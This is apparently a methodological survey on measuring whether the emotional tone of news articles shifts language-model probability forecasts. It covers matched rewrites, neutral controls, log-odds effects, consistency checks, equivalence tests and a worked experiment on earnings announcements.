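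A tone test needs stricter rules on hedging and length. Making a hedge firmer changes the evidence, so the test can't allow it. The length limit also needs to be narrower, since length ratios from 0.9 to 1.3 would allow one version to be 44 percent longer than another. The benchmark was built to contain misinformation, so some drift in meaning was acceptable. In one of its illustrations, experts who thought a policy could "potentially lead to losses" become experts warning of "a potential bankruptcy crisis". Losses and bankruptcy are different events, and a good forecaster should give them different probabilities.

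### Errors that look like a tone effect

The invented sentences below could all come from a longer article about the Halden bridge. In each, the rewriter has added emotion and accidentally changed something else.

| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "May" becomes "will" | More inspections may delay the opening. | More inspections will delay the opening, to the town's despair. |
| A number becomes vague | Crews have tested 17 of the 40 joints. | Crews have already tested nearly half of the joints. |
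| A cause appears | The chief engineer resigned on Tuesday. | The chief engineer resigned on Tuesday over the alarming cracks. |
| A hedge disappears | The other joints appear to be sound. | The other joints are wonderfully sound. |
| A source disappears | The contractor says that repairs are on schedule. | Repairs are splendidly on schedule. |
| The text grows | Repairs will take two weeks. | Repairs will take two long weeks. Crews must cut out each cracked joint, weld in a new one and test it. |

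Losing the original's uncertainty is probably the most common of these errors. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite single-sentence scientific findings as newspaper reports, with no instruction about emotion. Between 44 and 75 percent of the rewrites, depending on the model, expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Across the paper's rewriting tasks, most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Prompts designed to prevent this reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

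Suppose an article says the inspections may delay the opening and the repairs may finish early. An alarmed rewrite is likely to present the delay as certain, and a hopeful one is likely to do the same with the early finish. The two forecasts then move apart as they would if tone had affected them, and using more articles won't average out the error. If both versions present the same warning as certain, both forecasts will be lower than the one from the neutral version. A hopeful version that lowers the forecast is therefore a good reason to check whether the rewrite changed any hedges.

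Belem and colleagues also provide a way to detect changes in certainty. A judge sees two texts labeled only A and B, rates on a five-point scale which one expresses its main finding with more certainty, and repeats the comparison with the order swapped. If the judge picks a different text each time, the pair counts as a tie. A language model acting as the judge matched the average human verdict better than a typical person did, partly because people often disagree about certainty. Repeated rewriting can increase the number of sentences affected. One Claude model raised the certainty of 20 percent of medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five, so each tone version should be written directly from the neutral text, never from another version.

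Every version of the article has to use the same figure, because rewording a number can change the information as well as the tone. If the hopeful version replaces "17 of 40 joints" with "nearly half," which could also describe 19, a forecaster that reads it may assume more progress than one that reads the exact count. Rewriters may be tempted to dramatize numbers because real headlines often do. Zhou and Zhang found "numerical shock" in 20.7 percent of their Chinese headlines. Their scale puts it on the same level as emotional shock, but a tone test has to keep the two separate.

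The engineer's resignation is worrying either way, but a resignation *over the cracks* suggests that the damage is worse than the inspectors reported. Removing a source from the hopeful version makes the news too reassuring. A contractor has an interest in saying that repairs are on schedule, so a careful forecaster will discount the claim, but only if the article includes "the contractor says". *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) reports that models answering questions about documents often dropped attributions in this way, presenting concerns that an article attributed to a source as their own assertions.

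A longer version usually contains more details, and the details in the table make the repair sound harder. A rewrite can also lose details. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested fake-news judgments on celebrity stories rewritten in the style of hard news with their core claims intact. A rule that protects only the core claims would let a rewriter drop smaller facts, and losing them could change a forecast even if the forecaster were insensitive to style.

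### Harmless edits as a control

Models sometimes change their answers after *any* edit, which is a problem even when the two articles are perfectly matched. A neutral control measures this by pairing each emotionally loaded edit with a harmless one. The response to the loaded wording is then how much more the loaded edit changes the answer than the harmless edit does.

In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) used such controls with short reports of political violence and protest in Nigeria and Cameroon. Six models sorted the reports into categories such as battles, protests and violence against civilians. The researchers then changed a word or phrase and counted how often the category changed. In one example, an armed group "brutally" killed a bike rider in the loaded version and killed the rider "on Wednesday" in the harmless one. Other harmless edits replaced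 "said" with "stated" or "later" with "afterwards".

| Country | Edit | Category changed | Excess over harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Harmless edits | 4.4% | |
| Nigeria | "unprovoked" | 21.1% | 16.7 points |
| Nigeria | "using excessive force" | 19.3% | 14.9 points |
| Cameroon | Harmless edits | 12.2% | |
| Cameroon | "brutally" | 26.2% | 14.0 points |
| Cameroon | "using excessive force" | 14.9% | 2.7 points |
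| Cameroon | "violating human rights" | 66.7% | 54.4 points |

"Using excessive force" changed the category in 14.9 percent of cases in Cameroon, and harmless control edits did so in 12.2 percent, a difference well within chance. The 66.7 percent for "violating human rights" is 4 cases out of 6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 22 to 96 percent. For one model, Llama 3.2 3B, condemning phrases changed 17.5 percent of the answers in Cameroon and harmless edits changed 26.7 percent, although there were only 15 harmless edits.

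Running the same report twice would not have revealed this. Muki and Owolabi set the models to always choose the most likely next word, so the same report should have received the same answer each time.

Most of the loaded phrases change more than tone. An "unprovoked" attack is more likely to be violence against civilians than a battle, so a model that changes its answer may be right to do so. "Brutally" comes closest to changing only tone, and its excess of 14 points was barely statistically significant. Some of the controls also changed the meaning by replacing "two" with "three" or another number, which may have raised the baseline and made the excess look smaller than it was.

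In a forecasting test, the harmless edit should not change numbers, or days of the week if the question has a deadline. For the Halden article, a suitable harmless edit would change "found" to "discovered" and "kept" to "retained". It should alter about as many words as the loaded edit, in the same places. For whole rewrites, the equivalent control is a second neutral rewrite of the same article. If a forecaster's answers typically differ by 5 percentage points between two neutral rewrites and by 6 between a hopeful and an alarmed one, the forecaster is sensitive to wording, but there is little sign that it is sensitive to tone.

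## Eliciting the probability and computing the tone effect

Once the articles match, the tester gets probabilities from the forecaster and compares them. A model may give different answers when asked the same question twice, so the comparison has to separate the effect of tone from ordinary variation.

### Stated numbers and token probabilities

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one, and the model might answer "35%". A tester can also calculate the probability from how the model generates text. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester asks a yes/no question and reads off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the answer. If they are 0.21 and 0.49, the forecast is 0.21/(0.21 + 0.49) = 0.30.

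Khaybullina used this method with the letters A and B as the two answers. A small model may favor one letter whatever it stands for, so Khaybullina asked each question twice with the letters swapped and averaged the results. Recording the total probability of the two answers also helps. If "Yes" and "No" together get only 2 percent, the calculation compares two answers the model would almost never give.

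Token probabilities can reveal shifts too small to change a stated number, but they depend heavily on the text just before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given to test questions and measured the token probability of the same answers after different prompts. The average probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. A tester should therefore keep everything in the prompt except the article identical, including the last line of the instructions.

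Token probabilities also work better when a model answers immediately than when it reasons in writing first. By the end of its reasoning, a model has usually settled on an answer, and the probability of "Yes" is close to 0 or 1. Turning the reasoning off avoids this but may change the result. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a model on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers became steadily worse as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, they hardly changed until the share reached 90 percent. Kaplan measured harmful tendencies rather than forecasts, but reasoning could hide or remove a tone effect in the same way.

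For most tests, the stated probability is the better main measure because users see it and many commercial models don't provide token probabilities. Where token probabilities are available, they are a useful second measure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated on one measure and poorly on the other, so a report should always name its measure.

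### Round numbers and extreme answers

Models tend to state the same few probabilities repeatedly. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer test questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78 to 92 percent of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68 percent of the questions, but only 79 percent of those answers were right. Round numbers stayed common even on unusual scales such as 0 to 73, which suggests that models produce them partly because they are common in text. Forecasts of uncertain events may cluster less near 100, but they will probably still tend to be round numbers.

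Rounding can hide a small shift on one question, but the shift will still show up in the average over enough questions. Suppose a forecaster rounds to the nearest 5 percentage points, and an alarmed tone raises its unrounded forecasts by 1 point. About four in five rounded forecasts will stay the same and one in five will jump by 5 points, so the average still rises by about 1 point.

Extreme answers are a bigger problem. A model that already answers 100 percent cannot go higher in response to further supporting evidence, as Jhang (2026) points out in *Hearsay or Fact?*. Jhang found that asking for five weighted estimates instead of one makes extreme answers less common. The log odds of 0 and 1 are also infinite, so the tester has to set limits. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) raised answers below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowered answers above 0.99 to 0.99, which affected 7 to 10 percent of each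 model's answers, and checked that other limits led to the same conclusions.

It is better to choose questions to which the forecaster gives a probability between about 0.1 and 0.9 after a neutral article, because this avoids most extreme answers. The tester should choose them using runs separate from those in the comparison, so that chance results in the selection runs don't affect it.

### Why each version needs several runs

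Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model might answer 0.30 in one run and 0.38 in the next to the same prompt. The size of this variation is the noise floor. Setting the model to always choose the most likely word reduces the variation but may not remove it.

Potash's results give a rough idea of how noisy current models are. For seven models, Potash compared a directly stated probability with one calculated from the model's answers to related questions, and then reworded the questions. The gap between the two had a standard deviation of 0.16 in log odds for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.64 for Claude Haiku 5.5. These figures include the effect of rewording and combine several answers, so they are not exactly a noise floor, but they suggest that with many models, a shift of 0.3 on one question could easily be chance.

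The tester should run each version several times, perhaps five at first, and average the log odds. Every run needs a fresh conversation, because if the hopeful and alarmed versions appear in the same one, the model's second forecast may be influenced by the fact that both contain the same facts. If the real system reports the median of several forecasts, the tester should count each median as one run and repeat the whole process.

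The model sometimes refuses to answer or leaves out the probability. If this happens more often after alarmed articles, dropping those runs could bias the result. Jhang asked once more and, if the answer was still missing, checked whether the conclusion would still hold if the missing probability took its least favorable possible value.

### The signed tone effect

Suppose the question is whether an invented truce will fail before September 1. After several runs, the forecaster's average is 0.38 for the alarmed article and 0.27 for the reassuring one. The difference in log odds is

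ln(0.38/0.62) − ln(0.27/0.73) = −0.490 + 0.995 = 0.505,

or about 0.51. Since e^0.505 is 1.66, the alarmed wording moved the forecast, relative to the reassuring wording, as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.66.

The signed tone effect is the average of these differences over all n questions:

T = (1/n) × Σ [log odds after the alarmed version − log odds after the hopeful version].

If every question asks about a bad event, a positive T means that alarming wording makes the forecasts more pessimistic. Because T compares forecasts for the same question, it doesn't matter that some truces are much more fragile than others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) illustrates the benefit by comparing two models on 164 programming problems. Matching the results by problem and averaging repeated answers reduced the standard error from about 4 percentage points to 1 or 2.

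A tester should also report the change in percentage points, which is easier to understand but can mislead. Rises from 0.27 to 0.38 and from 0.02 to 0.13 are both 11 points, but the second would take much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 7.3.

Computing the tone effect from two forecasts is probably more reliable than asking the model how strongly the wording should count as evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports trying a similar direct question on the evidence that a forecasting system collects. When asked for the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the model gave inflated values that often had the wrong sign.

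### When opposite shifts cancel

If alarm raises half the forecasts by 0.5 in log odds and lowers the other half by 0.5, the signed effect is zero even though tone has changed every forecast. This could happen if the test mixes fearful and angry articles, or if the forecaster sometimes treats alarmed writing as unreliable and shifts its forecast in the opposite direction. The tester should therefore also report the mean absolute change, which ignores the direction of each shift.

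Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, give an example of how different the two averages can be. They asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, for the probability that a claim was true and, separately, for the probability that its opposite was true. These probabilities should add up to 1. For claims that fact-checkers had refuted, the average total was only 0.02 too high, but individual totals were off by an average of 0.29, some too high and others too low.

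The mean absolute change is positive even when tone has no effect, because repeated runs on the same article vary. If their standard deviation is 0.3 in log odds, two runs will differ by 0.34 on average. Averaging five runs for each version reduces this to 0.15. The tester should calculate the mean absolute difference between two sets of runs on a single version and report it next to the result for tone.

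Potash's method for separating noise from lasting inconsistency can also be adapted to tone. Pair up the runs, so that each question has k differences between the alarmed and hopeful versions. Let d be the average difference for a question, and s² the variance of its k differences, averaged over all questions. Then

typical size of the tone effect = √(average of d² − s²/k).

If the value under the root is negative, the estimate is zero. For example, if the average of d² is 0.13, s² is 0.20 and k is 5, the typical effect is √(0.13 − 0.04) = 0.30. If the signed effect in the same test were only 0.05, most of the shifts would cancel each other out.

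The correction can change how two models compare. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average absolute inconsistency in Potash's experiment, 0.26 in log odds. After the correction, GLM's lasting inconsistency was 0.11, compatible with zero, and Gemini's was 0.28. Averaging several answers from GLM would therefore remove much of its inconsistency, but doing the same for Gemini would help little.

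### Asking the question in both directions

The idea of checking a model's forecasts against each other comes from Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. In their negation check, they asked for the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it wouldn't, and checked whether the two added up to 1. In their paraphrase check, they reworded a question and checked whether the forecast stayed the same. GPT-3.5-turbo was inconsistent by more than 0.2 on 53 percent of the negation pairs and 31 percent of the paraphrased questions, compared with 11 and 12.5 percent for GPT-4. Asking the same question four times showed that randomness explained less than a fifth of these large inconsistencies.

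Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, expanded this to ten checks and allowed for small, harmless differences. A pair of forecasts failed the negation check only if it was at least as inconsistent as giving 0.5 and 0.6 to two events whose probabilities should add up to 1. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini still failed 58 percent of the negation checks and 56 percent of the paraphrase checks. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues also point out that a forecaster can pass both checks by always answering 50 percent.

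Later models have done better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes both robustness to prompt changes and logical consistency as "largely mature" in most of the models it covers. The two don't always improve together. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast reduced its paraphrase violations by a third but increased its negation violations by 46 percent.

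These studies changed the question rather than the tone of the news. A tone test applies the paraphrase check to the article, but it also needs the negation check. If a gloomy article lowers the forecaster's probability for "Will the truce hold?", it may have changed the forecast for the truce, or it may have made the forecaster more likely to answer No to any question. Also asking "Will the truce fail?" distinguishes these two effects. The table shows three patterns that look the same if the tester asks only whether the truce will hold.

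| Effect of the alarmed version | "Will the truce hold?" | "Will the truce fail?" |
|---|---|---|
| More pessimism | 0.73 falls to 0.62 | 0.27 rises to 0.38 |
| More leaning to No | 0.73 falls to 0.62 | 0.27 falls to 0.18 |
| Some of both | 0.73 falls to 0.62 | 0.27 rises to 0.30 |

If F is the shift in log odds for "fail" and H is the shift for "hold", then

pessimism = (F − H)/2 and leaning to No = −(F + H)/2.

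In the last row, F is 0.15 and H is −0.51, so the forecasts have shifted by 0.33 toward pessimism and by 0.18 toward No.

Imel and Qi's results suggest that the text a model reads can affect its leaning to Yes or No. In a simulation of people discussing rumors, Qwen's probabilities for a claim and its opposite added up to 1.18 on average. When the researchers gave the model an official source on the claim, the average fell to 0.89. They changed the information rather than the tone, but a tester can't assume that the leaning stays the same from one article to another.

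In the first row of the table, both forecasts moved toward 0.5, so alarm may have made the forecaster less certain rather than more pessimistic. The test should therefore include truces that the forecaster expects to fail after reading the neutral article. If the forecast of failure starts at 0.73, an equally strong increase in pessimism will raise it to 0.82, while a loss of certainty will lower it toward 0.5.

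Together, the two questions have to cover every possibility. For example, the tester must specify in the resolution criteria whether the truce counts as having held if a new treaty replaces it in August. The tester should also ask the questions in separate conversations. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its rate of large inconsistencies between opposite questions fell from 11 to 3 percent, but its rate of large inconsistencies between paraphrases rose from 12.5 to 17 percent.

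### The fact effect as a yardstick

The tone effect of 0.51 can be compared with a fact effect. Suppose a neutral article says that monitors recorded 3 ceasefire violations last week, and the forecaster puts the chance of failure at 0.32. When a second neutral article gives the number as 12, the forecast rises to 0.55. The fact effect is 0.95 in log odds, and the tone-to-fact ratio is 0.51/0.95, or 0.53. Changing the wording from reassuring to alarmed therefore moves this forecast about half as much as a fourfold rise in violations.

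The ratio depends on which fact the tester changes, and a trivial fact would make almost any tone effect look large. The tester should choose the facts before seeing any forecasts and describe them in the report. Ideally, knowledgeable people would agree that the facts are important. For a set of questions, the ratio should be the average tone effect divided by the average fact effect. Averaging the ratios for individual questions would give too much weight to those where the fact effect was close to zero.

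If the average fact effect is close to zero, as it will be for a forecaster that ignores the news, the ratio means little. A report should therefore give both effects along with the ratio.

### How forecasters respond to real news

For real news, a tester can use human forecasters as the reference. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built EvolveCast, which contains 1,613 pairs, each made up of a Metaculus question and a news update. They treated each new comment under a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for news from the previous week, and chose the article that best matched the comment. They then had six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters forecast with and without the news, and compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the average human forecast.

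The authors conclude that the models shifted their forecasts too little. Their main evidence is the error between the models' shifts and the human ones, but this error could also be large if the models shifted too far or in the wrong direction. The models' stated forecasts matched the direction of the human change (up, down or none) in only 22 to 35 percent of cases, while random guessing would match in about a third. When asked only which way the news should move the forecast, the best model matched in 49 percent of cases.

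Some features of the comparison may have made the models look less responsive than they were. The models gave their forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't match a human shift as small as 2 percentage points, yet any human change counted as movement. The human shift also covered everything forecasters had learned since the question's date. The models in the main experiment read only one update, and a small response to a single headline may have been reasonable.

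Models sometimes overreact rather than underreact. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models running series of experiments inferred more from new data than an ideal reasoner would.

EvolveCast varied whether the models saw news, so its results combine the effects of facts and tone. To isolate tone, a tester could write alarmed and hopeful versions of the same updates and measure the difference between the resulting forecasts. Comparing that difference with the shift in human forecasts would show whether tone affects the models as much as the news affected people, although the original article's tone may have influenced those people too.

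### What it takes to claim robustness

A tester who writes ten pairs of articles for each of 40 questions has 400 differences, but much less evidence than 400 separate questions would provide. If a forecaster is unusually sensitive to tone on one question, it will probably be sensitive in all ten pairs. If the true tone effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 between questions and 0.33 between pairs on the same question, treating all 400 differences as independent gives a standard error of 0.03, while the correct figure is 0.08. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analyzing model tests, notes that the correct standard error can be more than three times the usual one.

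Resampling whole questions, as Kaplan did, avoids this mistake. A computer draws 40 questions at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and keeps all the articles, runs and question directions that belong to each. It recalculates the tone effect and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the confidence interval. Questions about the same war or election should also be drawn together, since one piece of background knowledge may affect them all.

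To claim that a forecaster is robust to tone, the tester needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is small enough to ignore. A confidence interval that includes zero isn't enough, because a small test can produce one even if tone matters. For the equivalence test, the tester chooses a margin, such as 0.1 in log odds, and the forecaster passes if the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A margin of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for a forecast of 0.50 and 1 point for a forecast of 0.10.

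The tester has to set the margin before collecting data, since almost any forecaster will pass if the margin is wide enough. Kaplan fixed equivalence bounds in advance, and Jhang fixed the smallest effects that would count as important. A tenth of the fact effect is a reasonable margin. Centering the range on zero assumes that tone carries no information, so it suits tests in which the forecaster is told that a coin toss decided the wording. In other tests, the tester should center the range on the effect justified by the information the tone carries.

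The number of questions depends on how much the paired differences vary. With a standard deviation of 0.6 and a margin of 0.1, a forecaster whose true tone effect is zero will pass 90 percent of the time if the number of questions is

n = ((1.645 + 1.645) × 0.6/0.1)² ≈ 390.

The first 1.645 limits the chance of passing a forecaster whose true effect is at the margin to 5 percent. The second limits the chance of failing a perfectly robust forecaster to 10 percent, divided between the two ends of the range. With 100 questions, the confidence interval would extend almost 0.1 on each side of the estimate, so even a perfectly robust forecaster would almost never pass. Halving the margin would require four times as many questions. A forecaster with a true effect of 0.05, well inside the margin, would pass the 390-question test only about half the time.

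More runs per version reduce the number of questions the test needs, but each added run makes less difference. Suppose the true tone effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.4, and individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The test then needs about 710 questions with one run per version, 280 with five and 200 with twenty. Going from five runs to twenty reduces the number of questions by 80 but raises the number of forecasts from 2,800 to 8,000. The extra forecasts may be worthwhile if people have to write and check every article. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a more general formula for comparing two models, which also accounts for repeated answers.

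A forecaster with large shifts can pass this test if the shifts cancel out. To claim robustness convincingly, the tester should therefore also show that the typical effect, corrected for noise, is small and has a small upper confidence limit. The tester should check for pessimism and for leaning toward No separately, since a mixture of "hold" and "fail" questions can cancel out either one.

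## A worked test: upbeat and gloomy commentary on company earnings

Khaybullina's October 2026 experiment appears to be the closest anyone has come to testing whether tone changes a language model's forecast. In real earnings news, a rising share price, better-than-expected results and cheerful commentary often occur together. Using short, invented earnings announcements, Khaybullina reversed each signal independently and recorded how far six small models changed their answers about the next day's share price.

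### How the announcements worked

Earnings per share are a company's profit or loss divided by its number of shares. Analysts forecast this figure, and the consensus is their typical forecast. A company beats the consensus if its earnings per share are higher, so a loss of $2.00 a share beats a consensus loss of $2.30.

Khaybullina generated 24 sets of figures, or blocks. They varied in whether the company made a profit or a loss, whether the result was better or worse than the previous year's, and whether the gap between earnings and consensus was 2 or 15 percent of earnings. Each of the eight combinations had three blocks. Within a block, only the consensus changed. A profit of $2.00, for example, might beat a consensus of $1.70 in one version and miss a consensus of $2.30 in the other. The fact effect in this experiment is the difference between a beat and a miss.

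The share price had risen or fallen over the previous 20 days, by the same percentage in both versions. Sales matched expectations, the company left its guidance unchanged and the wider market was flat, so a forecaster had little else to base a prediction on.

Six pairs of comments set the tone. One pair was "I feel optimistic about this announcement" and the same sentence with "pessimistic" in place of "optimistic". Another described the news as "encouraging and impressive" or "disappointing and worrying". Each pair appeared in four blocks, labeled as opinion without new facts.

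Reversing the price movement, the earnings surprise and the tone gives eight versions of each block. Each version appeared once with the earnings first and the comment last, and once with the comment first, for a total of 24 × 8 × 2 = 384 scenarios per model. The model had to answer A if it expected the shares to react positively the next day, after allowing for the market's movement, and B if it expected them to react negatively. The score is the token probability of the positive answer divided by the sum of the two answers' token probabilities, averaged over both assignments of the letters. The tone effect is the average score after upbeat comments minus the average after gloomy ones. The models ran without random sampling, so run-to-run variation can't explain the differences.

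### Tone against earnings in six models

The table gives the signed effects in percentage points.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tone | Earnings | Recent price movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 30.4 | −0.2 | 16.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 | 6.5 | −0.1 | 6.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 | 45.0 | 6.6 | 20.8 |
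| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 9.8 | 86.8 | 10.7 |

Tone had a larger effect than earnings in five of the six models, although for TinyLlama both effects were close to zero. The three largest tone effects arose in quite different ways.

Phi-3.5-mini had the largest tone effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 33 to 57 points. The signed effect equals the mean absolute change, so essentially every switch from a gloomy to an upbeat comment raised the score. An earnings beat also raised the score in 87.5 percent of matched pairs, but usually by very little. The earnings news therefore affected Phi's score far less than the tone of a comment that the prompt had described as empty.

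Qwen2.5-1.5B's scores hardly depended on earnings. When a beat replaced a miss, its score rose in exactly half of the pairs. A simple formula using only the tone and the recent price movement reproduced 72 percent of the variation in its scores, and adding the earnings surprise didn't improve the formula. The model's scores appear to have reflected how many positive signs it was given.

Qwen2.5-7B looks much better. Its score rose in every pair when a beat replaced a miss. In percentage points, the tone effect was only 0.11 times the earnings effect, but the earnings alone often pushed the score close to 0 or 1, where tone has little room to move it. In log odds, the tone effect was 3.5 and the earnings effect 15.6, a ratio of 0.23. A shift of 3.5 would take a score of 0.50 to 0.97, but a score of 0.999 only to 0.99997. Every scenario contained a clear beat or miss, so tone might have mattered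 a good deal more in an announcement that met expectations exactly.

### What the controls rule out

Khaybullina also asked the models directly whether earnings had beaten or missed the consensus. One column below gives their accuracy on this question, which would be 50% if they guessed. The other columns give the mean absolute change in the forecast score, in percentage points, after three kinds of edit.

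| Model | Beat or miss identified correctly | Tone reversed | Office color changed | Sections reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 55% | 4.3 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 54% | 1.0 | 3.4 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64% | 30.4 | 2.6 | 11.1 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 51% | 6.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 84% | 45.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 10.9 | 5.7 | 7.6 |

The first column shows that three of the four smallest models did little better than guessing, and that Qwen2.5-1.5B was right on 75 percent of the profits but only 52 percent of the losses. These models can't have given a comment more weight than an earnings surprise, because they mostly failed to recognize the surprise. Phi usually did recognize it, so Phi is the clearest case of a model giving tone more weight than a fact available to it.

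The office color is the neutral control. For Qwen2.5-7B, changing it moved the score by 5.7 points on average, about half the 10.9 points from reversing the tone.

However, subtracting the office color figure from the tone figure would understate the role of tone. The signed tone effect was 9.8 points, so nearly all of the movement was in the direction of the comment. An irrelevant edit can also push scores consistently one way, and a signed figure for the office color edit would show whether it did. The office comparison used only 96 cases, from half of the blocks.

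Changing the tone moved Phi's scores 7 times as far as changing the office color, which was the control, and moved Qwen2.5-1.5B's scores 12 times as far. For the two smallest models, office color had a larger effect on the scores than tone did.

Moving the comment from the end of the announcement to the beginning changed Qwen2.5-7B's scores by 7.6 points on average, but tone had an effect in both positions, 10.8 points with the comment last and 8.9 with it first. In five of the six models, the effect was somewhat larger when the comment came last, just before the question. Always putting the emotional text at the end may therefore slightly overstate its effect.

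Khaybullina also removed the comments. Qwen2.5-7B's earnings effect rose to 97 points, from 87 with comments in the same section order, so the comments had been weakening its response to the facts. Phi's earnings effect stayed at about 6 points, so deleting emotional language from the news wouldn't fix its weak response to earnings.

The tone effect depended heavily on the form of the answer. On half of the scenarios, Khaybullina scored the words "positive" and "negative" instead of the letters. The effect rose from 3.8 to 28.8 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 6.5 to 18.8 for SmolLM2, but fell from 45.4 to 35.8 for Phi and from 13.4 to 9.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. One possible reason for the increases is that cheerful text makes a small model more likely to write "positive" whatever the question, which would be an effect on its choice of words rather than on its forecast.

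### From answer scores to forecasts

The scores compare the likelihoods of two answers, and nobody has checked them against real share prices. They can be far from sensible probabilities, as Qwen2.5-7B's earnings effect shows. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reports that after bad earnings news, shares did 0.79 percent worse than an S&P 500 fund the next day. If good news has an equal and opposite effect and daily returns after earnings have a standard deviation of 5 percent (a round figure for illustration), the chance of a positive reaction is about 56 percent after good news and 44 percent after bad. A well-calibrated forecaster would therefore move by about 13 points, whereas Qwen2.5-7B's score moved by 87.

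This makes the tone effect hard to interpret, since the experiment can't show whether the model exaggerates every signal equally or only the earnings. In the first case, its log odds are about 31 times too large, and scaling them down would leave a tone effect of 0.11, or roughly 3 points for a forecast near 50 percent. In the second, the tone effect could stay near 10 points, almost as much as the earnings should move the forecast.

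Upbeat or gloomy commentary might not change a model's stated probability at all. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed language models images unrelated to an investment, then had them choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Images with a positive mood increased risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but had little effect on the models' stated probabilities that the risky asset was good. Zheng varied the mood of images rather than the tone of news, but the result suggests that a change in a model's preferred answer may not reflect a change in its forecast.

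The models were also compressed copies, which store each parameter with fewer digits to save memory. Khaybullina compared scores from the compressed versions of the two smaller Qwen models with full-precision scores from an earlier pilot. On 48 test cases, the scores differed by an average of 15.6 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 6.2 points for the 1.5-billion one. The cases weren't chosen at random, but for the smallest model this difference is larger than the measured tone effect. The comparison didn't include Phi or Qwen2.5-7B, so the results for those two may not hold for the original models.

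The results also do not show that larger models are less affected by tone. Within the Qwen family, the tone effect rose from 4.0 to 30.4 points and then fell to 9.8 as size increased, and Phi, the second-largest model, had the largest effect. Models of different sizes also differ in their training. All six models answered immediately, without writing out any reasoning, whereas a forecasting system built on a current model would normally reason first.

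The range of wording is less of a concern, at least within the experiment. Khaybullina fitted a simple formula to the scores from five comment pairs and used it to predict the scores for the sixth. For Phi, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, this worked about as well as predicting a new set of earnings figures, which suggests that no single pair produced the result, although one person wrote all six.

### When the comment is somebody's opinion

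The comments express opinions as well as emotions. "This announcement leaves me upbeat about the shares" is almost a forecast, so a model that follows it may be deferring to someone's judgment rather than reacting to cheerful language. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, tested this kind of deference on 8,868 real reports by stock analysts. The first sentence of each report gave the analyst's rating of the stock as bullish, neutral or bearish. Language models gave their own ratings after reading the reports with the original rating, with a false rating, or without that sentence.

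GPT-5's answers matched the analyst's rating on 87 percent of reports when the rating was left out and 95 percent when it was included. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the share rose from 80 to 91 percent. When the rating was false, GPT-5's answers matched it on 34 percent of reports. At most about 13 percent could have matched by coincidence, because that is how often GPT-5's answers differed from the analyst's rating when no rating was included. Altering one sentence in a report of about 4,000 tokens therefore changed roughly a fifth of GPT-5's answers, and possibly more.

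Following an analyst's tone can be reasonable. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* describes earlier research which found that the tone of an analyst's report is associated with the same analyst's later changes to the target price, the price they expect the stock to reach. This suggests that tone can carry information the numbers don't yet reflect.

In Hu and Zhao's data, however, the analysts' ratings were barely more accurate than chance. Hu and Zhao graded each rating against the stock's market-adjusted performance over the next three months, counting the top 30 percent of stocks as bullish, the bottom 30 percent as bearish and the rest as neutral. Analysts rated 72 percent of the stocks bullish and nearly all the others neutral, and they were right 33.1 percent of the time. Assigning the same mix of ratings at random would have been right 32.7 percent of the time. A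 single report did not give the models enough information to detect this, so deferring to the analysts may have been reasonable even though it didn't work here.

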